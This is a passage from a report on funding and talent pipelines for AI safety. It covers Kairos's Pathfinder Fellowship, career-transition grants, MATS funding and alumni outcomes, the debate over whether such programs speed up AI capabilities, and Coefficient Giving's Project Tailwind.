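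AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy until July 2025, when it closed the program and passed most of them to Kairos, a nonprofit that Covarrubias and Topaz had launched nine months earlier to help people at the start of their careers enter AI safety (*Introducing Kairos*, 2024). Kairos already mentored group organizers. In its closing notice, Open Philanthropy said it still thought student groups were doing extremely valuable work, but that organizers benefited from more active support than it had given them, which confirmed Zabel's worry about support.

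### Kairos and the Pathfinder Fellowship

*Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes a program that combines Open Philanthropy's grants with Kairos's mentoring. Kairos kept the acceptance standard and funding level roughly the same. It gives most groups a payment card with a spending limit, whereas Open Philanthropy usually sent money to organizers' bank accounts. It also pairs new organizers with experienced ones. Only graduate students can apply for a stipend.

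The program has grown quickly. In the fall of 2025, Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. A year later, Kairos (2026) reported that it was supporting more than 100 organizers a semester, up from 15 when it began. In *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement from September 2026, Kairos said that its network had grown from a few dozen AI safety groups to nearly 100, and that the groups would have $9.5 million in funding over the next two years. That is about $48,000 per group per year if the number of groups stays the same, but Kairos plans to start groups at more top universities and to pay regional organizers who would each look after several groups.

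Kairos now makes the decisions about individual groups, but Coefficient Giving still provides much of the money. It has given Kairos $50 million for two years, which also covers a research mentoring program, workshops and new projects.

Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in one of its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff then checked each case. Kairos believes its programs were the main cause in a large fraction of these cases, partly because many of the people had had no contact with similar organizations. But the figure covers all of Kairos's programs, so it does not measure what Pathfinder achieved. It also counts only people who took part in a program themselves, while much of a student group's effect should be on members who never become Pathfinder fellows.

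Kairos also says that the most promising people in its programs (for Pathfinder, roughly the top 30% of fellows) now begin useful work in 5 to 9 months. It had earlier estimated one to three years, and had considered moving away from students for that reason. The shorter time supports Bergal's view that recruiting students can be worthwhile even if little time is left, but only for a selected minority, some of whom may have moved quickly by dropping out of university.

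One reader of the funding announcement warned that Kairos was starting too many things at once and probably overestimated how clearly it could tell whether each was succeeding. Another asked how Kairos would prevent the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. Someone who runs an AI safety group answered that so few people work on safety that training one safety researcher would probably be worth it even if Kairos also accidentally trained one capabilities researcher. The second reader was not satisfied, because safety research can itself make it easier for companies to build more powerful systems. Kairos's figure of 80 can't be used to resolve this disagreement, because it excludes anyone who went to an organization that Kairos does not consider aligned with its mission.

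## Training programs and grants for changing careers

Someone who has decided to work on AI safety, whether in a student group or later, may still need to earn a degree, build a research record or spend several months without a salary. Open Philanthropy also funded this preparation through grants to individuals and to organizations that train them.

### Grants to individuals

Open Philanthropy's grants to individuals began as an early-career program, for which it also considered applicants to its AI Fellowship. In 2023 it renamed the program "career development and transition funding" and opened it to people at any career stage, in any country. According to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, a grant can cover, among other things, graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and time to explore careers. Applicants must explain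 how their plan could lead to work that reduces global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI or biology. The plan can be uncertain, or even unlikely to work out, if the applicant has thought it through.

The funder describes hypothetical applicants it would consider. One has just finished a physics PhD and wants six months to study machine learning and try interpretability projects. Another is a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute to AI safety or governance. The professor would have been an odd fit for an early-career program.

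Coefficient Giving may turn down promising applicants who can get equivalent support elsewhere. This policy is closer to the Future of Life Institute's rule than to the AI Fellowship's terms. Some applicants with no other funder would still have changed careers by using savings or waiting longer. Bryce Cai, a startup founder who used a grant to move into AI safety, estimated that he would have been delayed by several months without it. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft and used her grant for a master's degree. She now tests advanced models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving selected these examples, so they do not show how often its grants work.

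Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* reports a total of $7,486,651 for 2022 to June 2025. That is about $1.2 million less than the AI Fellowship cost, but the money probably reached many more than 40 people, because most of the grants last less than a year.

By default, recipients get a single short grant with no renewal. PhD funding is the main exception to the short grant period. The team guesses that most recipients find paid work within a year, but anyone who quits a job for a grant risks the money running out before they do. One critic advised against quitting for a year's funding, because changing careers often takes longer and further support might depend on the funder's political or reputational priorities. The critic suggested negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding a backup funder. The team replied that recipients know the terms when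 they accept. This makes the terms fair to those who accept, but they may still deter experienced people with high salaries and families to support.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* proposed insurance for people who leave a job to start a field-building project. If the project failed and the founder could not find another decent job, the funder would pay $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years. A full claim would cost $120,000 to $300,000, but the commenter expected most founders to find work within a few months. The scheme would be expensive only if founders' fears of not finding work are justified.

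### The 2024 request for proposals

In 2024, Open Philanthropy replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects with two programs. One covers global catastrophic risks, effective altruism and other topics, and the other is the request for proposals on building capacity for transformative AI.

Individuals and organizations can apply to the second program for funding for courses, fellowships, conferences, professional groups, podcasts, documentaries, career advice or office space. Coefficient Giving suggests projects such as a retreat for law students interested in AI risks and an online course for software engineers who want to protect advanced AI models from theft or tampering. It had already funded several training programs in technical alignment, and thought subjects such as information security might be more neglected.

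The program is not meant to fund direct research. It is unlikely to pay an academic laboratory's general research costs, but it could pay for a mentoring program the laboratory runs. University groups have to apply elsewhere. The funder admits that research and training can be hard to distinguish, especially in programs that train people by having them do research.

### How MATS works

The best-known of these programs is MATS, which Stanford students started as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or remotely, under mentors from organizations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and the help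 of a research manager. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to the MATS home page.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short and to grade the others. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 original applicants.

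Open Philanthropy supported MATS from its early cohorts. Its grants for the sixth and seventh cohorts totaled nearly $5.8 million, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). The table lists four other sets of grants.

| Purpose | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Third cohort | $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy |
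| Fourth cohort | $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy |
| Support through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $2,641,368 | Open Philanthropy |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts, May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Good Ventures |
| Sixth and seventh cohorts, June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Good Ventures |
| Research projects, winter 2024–25 | $2,321,550 | Open Philanthropy |
| Total | $13,505,396 | |

The true total is higher, because Open Philanthropy also made a grant in April 2022, and MATS was still one of the capacity-building team's biggest grantees in 2026.

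### What happened to MATS alumni

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are active. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that around 80% of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, were still working in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly and without a formal definition of AI safety work. The dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who left the field may be less likely to do that.

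The latest MATS alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Asked how the program had helped, respondents most often mentioned research or technical skills (32), followed by a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better resume may only help one good candidate get a job that another would have taken, unless it helps the employer choose someone more suitable.

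*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), an earlier survey by the pseudonymous utilistrutil and colleagues at MATS, received replies from 72 alumni of the first four programs, a 46% response rate. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which together make up the often-quoted 78%. Because more than half of the alumni did not reply, the survey alone cannot establish the share among all alumni. That share would be about 36% if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work and about 90% if all of them were, though neither extreme is likely.

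In the same survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Because this figure combines the two answers, it does not show how many were confident. Some effects were negative. One person felt out of place in the AI safety community and became less involved, and another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Thirty percent would have taken part without a stipend, while 82% rated their peers as a significant or the most valuable part of the program, and 72% said the same of their mentors. This suggests that money alone, which is most of what an individual career grant provides, would not have had the same effect.

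Even a survey that every alumnus answered would lack a comparison group. As with the AI Fellowship, selection could explain much of the result, since the 2026 formula reduces the research score by up to 40% for applicants whose experience is far from the work they want to do. Applicants who stayed on the waiting list would be a reasonable comparison. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement, MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst would measure what an additional fellow or mentor is worth.

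### The worry about advancing AI capabilities

Several MATS mentors work at companies that are building the most capable AI systems, and some alumni take jobs there. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. A correction listed three such alumni, including two who had answered too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was at a program for startups meant to improve AI safety.

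Other figures are higher. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellowship alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, though those jobs may not all be in capabilities research. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, someone from MATS said that its alumni held about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. At that ratio, a program does net harm only if an extra capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The same person thought the balance was far more favorable, with one typical safety researcher perhaps offsetting 100 capabilities researchers.

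Another commenter there used numbers to illustrate the argument made in defense of Kairos, that safety gains proportionally more because it is the smaller field. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and MATS adds 500 to each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter made up these numbers and considered an even split very pessimistic.

The argument works if what matters is how much safety research people finish before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose it takes 100,000 working years of capabilities research to build such an AI. The original 10,000 capabilities researchers would need ten years, during which the 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 working years of research. With the new recruits, the AI would arrive after about nine and a half years, but safety researchers would have done about 14,300 working years by then.

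The argument fails if the absolute speed of AI progress is what matters. In this example, the world has lost almost six months, and a better ratio doesn't recover them. Governments may need that time to pass laws or negotiate treaties, and more safety researchers may not speed this up much. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 50% more researchers would not finish it 50% faster.

The example probably exaggerates the loss, because AI progress also depends on computing power, and the companies might have hired other people for the same jobs. The loss is also much smaller if most recruits go into safety. If eight went into safety for every one who went into capabilities, 1,000 recruits would bring the AI forward by about 40 days. The objection is serious for programs that send many people to capabilities teams, but weaker for MATS if its figure is right.

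One commenter made a broader version of the objection, arguing that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was loosely a result of earlier field-building, and that counting those companies would probably make the work strongly harmful overall. Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts the companies as a harm should also count the whole movement concerned about AI risk as a benefit, though he still found it plausible that the overall effect had been harmful. He thought some programs were extremely good and others extremely bad, depending largely on whether they led people into jobs that rewarded building more powerful AI or helped others understand what was happening. MATS is hard to classify this way because its mentors come from both AI companies and independent safety organizations.

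### The people the field lacks

In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organizations look for recruits who need little supervision. They rely heavily on references from people they trust, which helps explain why MATS alumni valued the references they received. Some wanted longer trials, because three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently. Organizations also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so growing the program takes more of senior researchers' scarce time.

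The shortages extend beyond research. Benjamin Todd and a colleague surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organizations in 2025 for 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. The leaders had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a capable person enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. For policy work, one to three years of policy experience seemed to be enough. Short grants to people who already have the other skills could therefore fill some of these gaps faster than a new PhD program.

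Coefficient Giving is itself short of AI grantmakers. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new one would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when the funder failed to hire one, such money usually went unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

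The blogger Scott Alexander was skeptical because another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving had told him the job required relatively senior people, perhaps with six years of experience, so a general appeal could waste thousands of applicants' time. He also named five organizations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them.

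Muehlhauser answered that recent graduates had done well as generalist grantmakers, but that the funder needed more experienced managers before it could hire many of them. He said a good organization might still lack money because it wanted other donors, because its extra spending fell below the funder's standard, or because staff had not had time to look at its latest request. Only the last reason involves a shortage of grantmakers, so more hiring would close some but not all of the gaps Alexander saw. Another commenter pointed out that the successful graduates Muehlhauser named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford, which suggests that few beginners could get such jobs.

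Coefficient Giving has tried to make better use of its existing staff. It said in September 2026 that a typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Its technical safety staff also mentor MATS fellows. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, generalists, a group the funder finds hard to hire, need slightly less technical background.

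### Project Tailwind

Even with more grantmakers, the funder could not support projects that nobody had proposed. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Muehlhauser described what he called active grantmaking, in which staff identify a project that should exist, look for someone to lead it, and persuade that person to take the money and adapt the plan. The gaps he listed included better systems for reporting AI incidents and technology for verifying international treaties. Active grantmaking takes much more staff time than assessing applications, so the funder was hiring recruiters to help.

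In September 2026, Coefficient Giving issued a public call for founders. Its *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and medicine, which has trial regulators, and calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". The project includes talent scouts, a reward for successful referrals, and events where founders can pitch their ideas.

Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three levels of funding. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization over 18 to 36 months. The largest grants start at $20 million and may exceed $200 million. A single grant at the second level could be larger than the total that the career transition program gave out between 2022 and mid-2025. Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, which makes leaving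 a job less risky than with a short personal grant. They can also apply for more money as soon as the work is going well.

Coefficient Giving thinks that many people at leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. Critics fear that training programs send people to those companies, but recruiting founders from them would draw people away, although the companies could hire replacements. It would also bring experienced people into the field, whereas a founder who leaves an existing safety organization creates a vacancy there. Either way, new organizations need managers and senior researchers, so Tailwind could worsen those shortages before it eases them. The funder advises founders to talk first to people already working on the problem, and will also consider paying for a new team within an existing organization.
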